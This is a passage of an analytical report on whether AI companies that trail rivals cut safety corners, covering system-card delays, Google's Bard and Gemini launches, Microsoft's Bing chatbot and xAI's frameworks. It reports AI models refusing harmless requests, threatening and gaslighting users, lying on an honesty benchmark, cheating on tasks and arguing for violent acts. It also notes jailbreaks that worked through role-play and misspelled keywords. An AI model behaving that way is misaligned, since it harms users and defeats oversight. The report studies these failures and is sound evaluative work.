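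Outsiders given access before launch have less to gain from a quick release than the company does. Both sides know what access the testers had, though they may not publish it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final version. A yes-or-no checklist would leave out these details and still give GPT-5.5 full marks for outside testing. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, had the highest ECI score of any public model at the time, so OpenAI was not trailing when this happened.

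The number of safety staff indicates how much safety work a company can do, but not how much it did on a particular model. Outsiders have to estimate the number from job advertisements, author lists and employees' online profiles, and must decide whether to count people who moderate content or protect the servers. Even a large team may have no power to stop a launch. The number is more useful for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies, because a company's job titles will probably mean much the same from year to year.

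When safety staff ask for a delay and executives launch anyway, the overruled objection is the most direct evidence of accepted risk, because the company knew of the concern. It is also the hardest to observe, since the public learns of it through resignations, lawsuits and anonymous interviews, if at all. Counting such cases can make a more careful company look worse, because managers will sometimes overrule staff who feel free to object, while a company with no safety team has no such objections to count. The objection may also have been mistaken.

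Withdrawals after launch are the easiest sign of a careless release to observe. A company that pulls a model or feature within days has usually missed a problem, or knew about it and released the product anyway. But withdrawing a faulty product is careful, and a company that left one running would look better on this measure. Popular products are also more likely to be withdrawn because they have more users to discover their faults. Meta could hardly withdraw its open-weight Llama models, since people can keep using the copies they have downloaded. The measure also misses faults that companies fix without a withdrawal. When Grok 4 was found to be searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering, xAI changed the model's standing instructions and left it online.

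The seventh indicator, documentation lag, is the only one that outsiders can in principle calculate to the day for every release. It measures how promptly a company informs the public, and is only an indirect sign of how much checking the company did.

### Working out the documentation lag

The subtraction needs a launch date, which can be hard to determine. Epoch AI's datasets contain three different dates for xAI's Grok-3 mini: February 19, April 9 and June 24, 2025. Presumably they refer to different versions or ways of getting access. If xAI had published a card on April 9, it would have been 49 days late by the first date, on time by the second and 76 days early by the third. OpenAI's o3 has two dates that are 117 days apart. Gradual launches also make the date less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a model that is "rolling out", without specifying when an ordinary user could first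 try it. Defining launch as public availability, as this report does, settles most cases if everyone applies it to the same version, but it excludes time when only selected partners had the model.

The end date is also hard to determine. A company may publish two pages at launch and the full card a month later, or revise a card without keeping the old version online. The fairest end date is when the company first published results of safety tests on the released model, and finding it may require archived copies of the page.

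Musk presented Grok 4 late on July 9, 2025, and users could access it immediately. When Nolan's article appeared on July 17, there was still no system card, and xAI had not answered questions about whether one existed. The lag between release and system card was therefore at least eight days. Recording it as exactly eight would be wrong, but omitting it would be worse, because leaving out releases without a card would remove the slowest companies from the average and make the industry look faster to publish them than it is.

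The next table applies the same approach to ten releases, two from each company. Launch dates come from Epoch AI and refer to the version it tested, so the public may have had an earlier version of some models. The fourth column compares the company's best public model on the launch date, counting the new one, with the best from any rival. A dash in the last column means that neither Epoch AI's data nor Nolan's article gives a date for the card, not necessarily that the card was late or missing.

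| Release | Company | Launch | Position in model quality (ECI points) | Documentation lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 31, 2025 | 2.0 ahead | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 6, 2025 | 11.6 behind | – |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 14, 2025 | 2.0 behind | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 22, 2025 | 4.0 behind | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 9, 2025 | 0.6 behind | At least 8 days |
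| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 2.8 ahead | – |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 8, 2026 | 6.0 behind | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 9, 2026 | 0.8 behind | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 24, 2026 | 0.8 ahead | – |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August 12, 2026 | 6.3 behind | – |

One minimum figure out of ten cannot establish a pattern, and even that one fits the claim only if position is measured by product use. xAI was behind on that measure when it left Grok 4 undocumented, but it was level with the leader in model quality.

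Nolan adds that Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing their system cards in the preceding months, but doesn't give dates. Google's models were as good as the leader's for most of that time. OpenAI had the most used chatbot and usually the best model, so being behind probably doesn't explain its late cards. Pressure on the whole industry, or a general habit of treating the card as paperwork to finish later, would explain them better.

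The rules for publishing cards also depend on a company's position. In July 2023 several leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on major new models, but only those more powerful than the best already available. A company whose new model is weaker than the leader's can publish nothing and still keep that promise. GPT-4.1 was weaker than a model OpenAI had released four months earlier, so OpenAI could argue that the promise didn't cover it, even though the company was close to the front. xAI did not join the 2023 promise, though it signed a broader set of commitments in Seoul the following year. If trailing companies are found to publish later, that may be partly because they had promised less.

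Filling in the other nine lags would help, but the ten lags amount to only five cases because releases by the same company share managers and habits. If three of the companies were trailing and two were leading, the three trailing companies would be the three slowest one time in ten by chance, even if caution had nothing to do with position.

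## Google's launch of Bard after ChatGPT

Google had working chatbots from 2020 onward and kept them from the public for more than two years. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which left Google behind in product use. Google opened sign-ups for its own chatbot, Bard, 111 days after that release. Google had the same chief executive and main business throughout, which makes its behavior before and after ChatGPT's release easier to compare.

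### Why Google held LaMDA back

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project, and Google described it in a research paper in 2020. His team wanted to release it, at least to a limited group, as OpenAI had first done with its early model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said Google's leaders refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The Wall Street Journal reported his account in a March 2023 investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

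Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). He and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, build it into the Google Assistant and put a demonstration online. Google experimented with LaMDA in the Assistant but never allowed the public demonstration. Both men left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company.

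Google gave responsibility as its reason for caution. About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, its vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, told the Associated Press that it would be irresponsible for Google to let people mass-produce text without controls (O'Brien, 2023, *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). At a company meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022), Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt it more, because people have to trust its answers. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said Google was moving more conservatively than a small startup would, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

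Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned most of its nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue from search advertising, and chatbots are badly suited to showing ads. In the May 2023 Washington Post article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had left to start a competing company, said Google had held back to protect its revenue, not out of caution. If he is right, Google cared less about safety than its restraint before ChatGPT suggests.

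Some of Google's internal critics had lost influence long before ChatGPT. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, lost their positions in December 2020 and February 2021 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, although Google denied that it had fired Gebru. In January 2022 Google refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a critical paper. But the company still kept its chatbots from the public, so it had not yet become visibly less cautious about releases.

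### Code red

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red", according to a New York Times article that beSpacific excerpted. Pichai later denied declaring one, as Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI* notes, but other evidence shows that Google changed course. Its top lawyer, Kent Walker, told a council of research and safety executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and asked them to fast-track projects. Some replied that they would maintain safety standards. Jen Gennai, whose Responsible Innovation group checked products against Google's AI principles, described the meeting to her staff, and the New York Times reviewed a recording for an article republished as Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In an internal presentation, Google also described a fast-track review process called the "Green Lane" and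 said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in releasing AI.

Bloomberg's April 2023 investigation, republished in full by Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. Google scored each product in several categories to judge whether it was ready for release. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that products still had to score 100 percent in areas such as child safety. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, they might not need 99 percent, and "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough.

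If the fairness score was the share of test answers without bias, lowering the threshold from 99 to 85 percent would allow fifteen times as many biased answers. Bloomberg does not explain what the score measured, so the real change may have been much smaller. Gennai was also suggesting what might happen, not announcing a rule. But the Washington Post later reported that Google had lowered its requirements for launching experimental AI tools to smaller groups, with new metrics in areas such as fairness.

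### From announcement to launch

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own chatbot. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, said that "trusted testers" would get it first and the public would get it in the coming weeks. Bard used a much smaller version of LaMDA. Pichai's stated reason was that a smaller model needs less computing power and can therefore serve more people, though the choice is sometimes taken as a precaution.

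The announcement included an animation of Bard listing discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that a nine-year-old might enjoy. Bard claimed that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had done that in 2004. News of the error spread on February 8, the day Google showed Bard again at an event in Paris, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value. Investors may have been as worried about Microsoft's progress as about the error. Google had a great deal to lose, and a quick fact-check would have caught the error, so it looks more like a hasty mistake than a deliberate risk.

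On March 21 Google began letting people in the United States and the United Kingdom join a waitlist for Bard. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, called it "an early experiment" and admitted that it had got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. Bard often offered several drafts of an answer. It also linked to Google Search so that users could check its answers, and limited the number of exchanges in a conversation. Google soon eased the access limits, and by mid-June it was rolling Bard out in more than 180 countries and 40 languages (Fortune, 2023).

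### The disputed risk evaluation

Google employees had warned against launching Bard. In February one wrote in an internal message that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to release it. Nearly 7,000 employees viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. Shortly before the launch Google asked staff to try Bard, and one called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and another that its scuba diving advice could kill. Workers told Bloomberg that Google had told its safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of its generative AI products.

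In a formal review in March, two members of Gennai's group recommended blocking Bard's launch because they believed it was not ready, even with its safeguards. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had missed. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

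The two sides disagree about how severe the risks were, but less about the recommendation, because Gennai's reply explains why the recommendation didn't belong in the document. If she removed it, the senior leaders may not have known that two reviewers opposed the launch. Her explanation also suggests that calling Bard an experiment left the reviewers without a say on the most important question, whether to launch it.

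Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and it was still investing in the teams working on it. It also said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. A few employees told Bloomberg that the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. One employee told the Washington Post that a list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard was "reasonably clear and relatively robust", although others thought the scoring was largely for show.

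Most of these accounts are anonymous, and unhappy employees are probably more willing to talk to reporters. The newspapers may have interviewed some of the same people, so their reports may not be fully independent. But Gennai answered on the record, and nobody disputes that specialists whose job was to assess the risks thought Bard was not ready.

### Lower standards, unknown testing time

Google probably lowered its standards, and the evidence is better on this question than on the others. The company nearly said so when it told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for release, and that amid so much excitement it had wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

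The best defense of the launch is that a limited release doesn't need to meet the same standard as a full one. A chatbot that gives harmful answers twice as often but has a hundredth of the users does less harm in total. This defense became weaker as Google expanded access over the next three months, unless Bard's scores also improved, and no public account shows whether they did. Employees also told Bloomberg about a less respectable reason for calling Bard an experiment, which was that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of anything with that label.

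It is unknown whether Google shortened its safety testing. Google certainly developed the product faster, but no source gives the length of its safety tests before or after the code red. Trusted testers had Bard for at most 43 days before the first public users did, but Google's reviewers had been examining LaMDA and its predecessor for years. The length of the full testing period therefore depends on where one starts counting.

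Google disclosed less after ChatGPT, though mainly about research. In February 2023 Dean told his staff to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products, because OpenAI had been keeping up by reading Google's papers. This policy protected trade secrets and is little evidence of whether Google hid safety test results. Google's refusal to publish El Mhamdi's paper is more relevant to safety, but it happened before ChatGPT existed.

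Google fell behind in those months, but it also saw from ChatGPT that people would happily use an unreliable chatbot. Nick Fox, a Google executive, recalled his surprise at this in Smith's (2026) interview, *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*. Google therefore had better evidence in February 2023 about both the demand for a chatbot and the harm one might do, and may have launched Bard for that reason rather than because it was more willing to take risks. But the reviewers had also seen ChatGPT's launch and still advised against releasing Bard.

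Google became less careful than it had been, but not clearly less careful than OpenAI, the leader. OpenAI had made ChatGPT available to anyone with an internet connection, while Google began with a waitlist in two countries. After Bard's launch, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested it on 100 false narratives about subjects such as vaccines and the Holocaust, spending up to 15 minutes on each. The group reported in *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat* that Bard usually refused or disagreed when asked simple questions, but role-play and misspelled keywords often got past its safeguards. Bard promoted 78 of the narratives without any correction. That is a bad result, but NewsGuard had found that OpenAI's GPT-4 would promote all 100 falsehoods on a different list. The two tests are too different to show whether Google, the trailing company, had weaker safeguards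 than OpenAI.

The Bard case is therefore much stronger evidence that a company becomes less careful when it falls behind (the first prediction) than that trailing companies are less careful than leaders at the same date (the third).

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft moved even faster than Google. Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, noted that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had long been a distant second to Google's. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of Bing with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. According to Entrepreneur, early users documented the chatbot threatening them, flirting with them and trying to make them doubt their own memories. Within weeks Microsoft limited the length of conversations to make aggressive or creepy answers less likely.

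Microsoft's ethicists and other employees also warned in 2022 that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. That October, Microsoft moved most of one of its largest ethics teams into other groups. It laid off the rest in mid-March 2023, after the team had documented further concerns about Bing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing.

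The timing weakens this case as support for the claim about trailing companies. Microsoft had been far behind in search for years, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that OpenAI's technology was ready in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. So a recent fall in position can't explain the haste. But Microsoft suddenly had a chance to catch up, and Futurum Group's *A Wild Week as Tech Giants Microsoft and Google Reveal AI-Powered Search* estimates that one percentage point of the search market was worth roughly $2 billion. This fits the fourth prediction, that a company takes more risks when it could realistically gain something by hurrying.

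Microsoft executive Sam Schillace gave a different reason to hurry in an internal email in March 2023. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes with a head start of weeks, so it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things Microsoft could fix later. That reasoning would also lead a company that was ahead to hurry.

Whether Microsoft was trailing is also debatable. It was behind in search use, but its chatbot relied on the leading lab's technology and reached the public six weeks before Google's. Google was the company trailing in chatbots, and it capped exchanges with Bard from the first day, while Microsoft added a limit of this type only after complaints. A follower that learns from its rival's mistakes would do this, but there is no evidence that Google copied the idea from Microsoft. A Verge reviewer who spent a few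 hours with Bard at its launch reported in *Google bard ai chatbot hands on test* that it declined romantic advances and showed no hidden personality, although a colleague coaxed it into sexual role-play.

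## Google's 2024 failures and what changed as it caught up

By February 2024, Google had renamed its chatbot Bard to Gemini and added a tool that could generate images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that the tool's images included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it appeared to refuse to draw white people. Google switched the feature off on February 22, about three weeks after launch, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

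### Why Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president for Search and advertising blamed two faults (Raghavan, 2024). First, Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. (He didn't specify whether this tuning meant further training or hidden instructions added to requests.) But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range is plainly wrong, such as historical scenes, so the tool seems to have applied it even to a German army unit of the 1940s. Second, the model became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

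Raghavan called the images "embarrassing and wrong". He set no date for the feature's return and said Google would first improve it significantly and test it extensively. In a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". He presumably thought the process before this launch had been inadequate.

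Better testing would probably have caught the first fault, since a single request for an image of a Second World War soldier could have revealed it. Google needed a tester who thought to ask about history more than it needed more time. The refusals would have been harder to catch, because a fault that develops over time can appear after testers have finished.

A leading company could have made the same design error. Google was trying to correct a known flaw in image generators, and any developer with users around the world has a reason to do that. Google added a precaution without checking its side effects, whereas a reckless company would more likely have left precautions out.

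Fox Business' *Former Google employee* gives a harsher explanation, based on a single anonymous source. The former employee said that Google took "shortcuts" to catch up with ChatGPT and that executives stopped caring about fairness and bias. Most of the account concerns the disputed 2023 review of Bard, with little about the image tool, but it also describes Google's internal review process. According to the source, product teams did not have to work with the fairness team and could refuse reviewers' requests to run tests. Google assigned reviews through an online form that sent no alerts, and many reviewers had no technical background. The source also said that the risk assessment shifted from harm to users toward risk to Google's business. Google replied that these were old claims from one former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

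Google probably hadn't stopped caring about bias, since it built an image tool that overdid diversity. The source's account could still explain how such a crude fix reached the public, because the people who knew most about fairness may never have examined it. The source also said that Google employees who want promotion have to launch products, which would encourage haste whether or not the company was behind.

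### AI Overviews and the glue on the pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to everyone using its search engine in the United States. Within days, one had suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, and another had relied on satire to answer a question about how many rocks to eat.

Google's *AI Overviews* explains how this happened. The language model that writes the summaries works with Google's ranking system and is meant to present only information that the top search results support. This makes it less likely to invent things, but the accuracy of a summary still depends on those pages. Almost nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat or written seriously about it. One of the few relevant pages was a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website, and the system presented it as an answer. The glue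 advice came from an old forum post, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

Some of the most alarming examples were fakes. Google said it had never shown the overviews on smoking while pregnant, leaving dogs in cars and depression that people shared widely in screenshots. It acknowledged the answers about rocks and glue, and a few cases where the system had misread a web page and stated something false. Google encouraged people to check the screenshots by repeating the searches, but once it had changed the system, a new search could not prove what the system had shown a week earlier.

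A lack of testing time doesn't explain these errors well. Google had offered an earlier version to volunteers since May 2023, a year before the launch. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that summaries seemed to appear less often at launch than in the trial, so Google may already have become more selective. Google also said it used red-teaming, samples of typical queries and tests on a share of real search traffic. Typical queries would not have revealed the problem with rocks, because people only began asking about them after the screenshots spread. A red team could have found it by asking absurd questions. But the underlying fault was that the system relied on top search results even when the only one was a joke, and another year of the same tests might well have missed that.

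Google then made more than a dozen changes. It improved the detection of nonsensical questions that should not get a summary, and limited the use of satire and humor. It also restricted the use of forum posts and other user-generated content in answers that could mislead people, and tightened the rules for health questions. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, not factual errors. On accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews matched featured snippets, an older feature that highlights information from a web page, in its tests.

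The case gives little support to the claim that companies take more risks with safety when they fall behind, because Google dominated search and its models were roughly level with the leader's by July 2024. It still trailed in chatbot use, and fear of losing searches to ChatGPT may have made it keener to launch. Google's leaders had cited people's trust in its answers as a reason for caution, but seventeen months later the company put a language model's answers into Search. It kept accepting this risk, which it had once refused, as its models caught up.

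### In front with Gemini 2.5 Pro

The reversal test requires a period after Google had caught up, and there was one in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, and it scored two points above the best rival model on Epoch AI's index. Fortune (2025) reported Google's claim that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

Google's disclosure did not improve. The company released the model without a model card and published a six-page one three weeks later. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google's longer report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated June 17, almost three months after the launch.

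Google's leading position made the delay harder to excuse. Fortune pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly strong enough to fall under the 2023 White House promise on safety reports. Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, promising to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks and to disclose whether outside bodies had taken part in the testing. The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release broke these commitments.

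On August 29, 2025, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers made the same accusation. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. They asked the company to publish safety results on a set timeline for every release, name the outside testers and give the exact testing dates.

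Google told Nolan that it was keeping its commitments and that the British institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. If so, the model had undergone more testing than its model card showed, and Google's clearest failure was in disclosure. But Google did not tell Nolan whether the outsiders had finished testing before the public release in March, which matters more for judging how careful the release was.

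The two sides also disagreed about when a model counts as released. Google called the March version a "preview" and said a detailed report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. In 2023, when Google was behind, it had similarly called Bard an "experiment" to justify launching it before it was ready. Google used such labels both when it trailed and when it led, so they look more like a company habit than a response to falling behind.

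Other companies disclosed no more than Google that spring. Meta, which was far behind, published a similarly brief model card for Llama 4, and OpenAI, which was close to the front, published no safety report for GPT-4.1. Industry-wide pressure or lax standards would explain this better than any one company's position in the race.

### Gemini 3 Pro and harmful persuasion

Gemini 3 Pro put Google 2.8 points ahead in November 2025, but in one respect the model was less safe than its predecessor. A model that refuses to help with a crime may still agree to persuade someone else to commit it. To test for this, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, instructed recent models to argue for acts such as murder, torture and child sexual abuse, and counted how often they tried (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*).

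| Model and conditions | Attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with two sentences removed from the instructions | 75% |
| GPT-5.1, either reasoning setting | About 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, either reasoning setting | About 0% |

The researchers needed no jailbreak to get these results. The size of the decline depends on how long the model reasons before answering. At the high reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro did better than its predecessor, although the two figures may not be strictly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic had reduced the rate almost to zero, so Google could probably have done the same. The test measures willingness to persuade, and the researchers could not ethically test whether real people would be convinced.

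Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found that the model was more likely than earlier ones to try to manipulate people, as Kowal and colleagues note. Google saw no evidence that it manipulated them more effectively. But the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and the test had too few data points to show whether that was chance. Google deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result. If Google had the result before launch, though, it released the model with a known weakness while it was in the lead.

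It's less clear that Google deliberately lowered a standard. Kowal and colleagues tested successive versions of Gemini Pro and found that the rate of attempted harmful persuasion rose and fell sharply from one release to the next, with no overall trend. On every date for which the earlier comparison has a score that year, Google was within three points of its best rival. Such small changes in position can hardly explain the swings. More likely, Google wasn't checking this behavior consistently. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash also attempted harmful persuasion less often than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas in the second generation the Flash models were less safe than Pro.

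### Behind again, and more careful

By August 2026 Google was clearly trailing in model quality again. Pichai had said a major new model would come out in June, but Google never released it. The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google's DeepMind laboratory, had stepped aside and several leaders of the Gemini project had left. Google had also begun to advertise its models' low cost more than their abilities, which let it compete without having the best model. If falling behind makes companies hasty, we would expect Google to have rushed its next top model.

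When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, it initially gave the model only to selected cybersecurity partners, to keep hackers from misusing it (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The US government also got early access. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. On October 13 Kavukcuoglu announced that the model was available to everyone.

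Two hours later, Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's card, by contrast, had come three weeks late. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for that first card. About 15 of those pages cover harmful manipulation, the area in which Gemini 3 Pro had done badly. The report has sections on outside testing for manipulation, hacking, and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

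About 30 more pages cover loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop a model. They include an assessment of whether Argon cheats on tasks or oversteps its instructions.

The evidence of greater care has limits. The public got access only 13 days after the restricted release, while Bard's trusted testers had up to 43 days before the public could join. A long report can also describe weak tests. The months of delay before September may not have been for safety. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) recalled that Axios had attributed the delay partly to poor morale at DeepMind. She also cited anonymous claims in Bloomberg that some employees found Argon's performance lacking. Google called those claims inaccurate.

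Government pressure may explain the phased release better than a change in Google's own views on safety. In June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two publicly released models, then set up the voluntary vetting process that Google joined. The day before Google announced Argon, Pichai and other executives signed an accord at the White House on policing the risks of their own systems. Anthropic had also set a precedent by restricting its Mythos Preview model. Google also had more reason to be careful with Argon than with Bard because Argon is skilled at finding software flaws.

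Google was not consistently more cautious when its models ranked higher against competitors'. It showed little caution when it trailed in 2023, did not clearly become more cautious when it led in 2025, and became more cautious when it was behind again in 2026. Google led by only two or three points in 2025, so its behavior that year would fit the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

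The record fits the claim more easily if a company's position is measured by product use. OpenAI still had the most used chatbot in 2025, so Google was still trailing by that measure when it published its late card and released Gemini 3 Pro. But that also means Google had not caught up, so there was no change in its position to test the claim against. If Google still trailed in use in October 2026, its greater care with Argon counts against the claim by this measure too.

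## xAI's safety documents and Grok incidents

Unlike Google, which had chatbots for years before it fell behind in their use, xAI has been behind in use from the start. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, when ChatGPT was already popular, so there is no earlier period in which xAI led and might have been more careful. Its position in model quality did change, from clearly behind in the spring of 2025 to level with the leader that July and behind again by November. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and completed a stock market listing in June, according to Park (2026) in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*. The AI business now calls itself SpaceXAI.

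### From a draft policy to regular model cards

On February 10, 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework and promised an updated version within three months. The update is dated August 20, 102 days after that deadline. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, so it put no limits on the Grok that people were already using. In a version dated February 20, xAI (2025) listed tests it might use, but it wrote each limit as "X%" with an example and left the real limits for later. The example for a test of practical virology skills was 15 percent, while expert virologists average 22 percent.

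On July 9, two months after the missed deadline, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher, called this "reckless". Anthropic competes with xAI, so its staff have an interest in making xAI look bad. Microsoft has less of one because it sells access to Grok 4 through its Azure cloud service, although it is also a major investor in OpenAI. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, the catalog entry for Azure customers, describes the model as less aligned than others Microsoft had evaluated, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

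xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, which makes the documentation lag 42 days. The delay mattered because of what xAI had found. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored at least 60 percent on the text questions of the virology test, far above the experts' average. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and said it had deployed filters to block detailed help with biological weapons. For six weeks, outsiders could not know how capable the model was in this area or whether those filters existed.

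More reassuringly, the card reports that Grok 4 answered at most 1 percent of clearly harmful requests, even when testers used common jailbreaks, though the figure rose to 14 percent for malicious tasks that required several actions. But these figures describe the version that customers were using in August, after xAI had changed the model's instructions at least once. They don't show how Grok 4 behaved on July 9. xAI may well have tested it before launch, as its adviser Dan Hendrycks said, but the card doesn't establish when the tests took place. xAI did state in its next card, the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, that it had evaluated that model before release.

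The framework that xAI (2025) published with the first card finally set numerical limits, but only two. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. In MASK, testers question a model in a situation where a lie would be useful, ask separately in a neutral setting to find out what it believes, and check whether its first answer contradicted that belief. Grok 4 passed, lying 43 percent of the time. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic dangers the limit was supposed to address.

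xAI also softened some of its promises. In the draft, it wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system whose continued operation made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. By August this had become "may". The draft had hedged its whole list of emergency steps with the word "potentially", so the practical difference is perhaps small. A clearer lapse followed within weeks. xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated the new framework, according to company documents described by Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Missing a deadline could be a matter of too few staff. Releasing a model that fails a standard the company has just written is a decision to accept the risk, unless nobody compared the results with the policy.

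xAI published cards routinely after that, with xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) in April. For both, xAI reused the refusal test from Grok 4's card. Reusing the test makes it easier to compare models, but a test becomes less informative when a company has had more than seven months to train models that pass it. xAI (2025) reissued its framework on December 31, 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety policies.

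Even so, Grok 4.5 launched without a model card. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release on July 8, 2026, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated July 14. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53 by not publishing the required report at launch. Hendrycks directs the center, so it had little reason to exaggerate xAI's failings. SpaceXAI said the card was mainly meant to detail the model's capabilities. About 8 of the card's 22 pages cover dangerous abilities, refusals and honesty.

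Those pages include a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent. Grok 4's rate was 43 percent, but the two figures can't be compared because SpaceXAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. The new rule is defensible, since an actor reading lines isn't lying.

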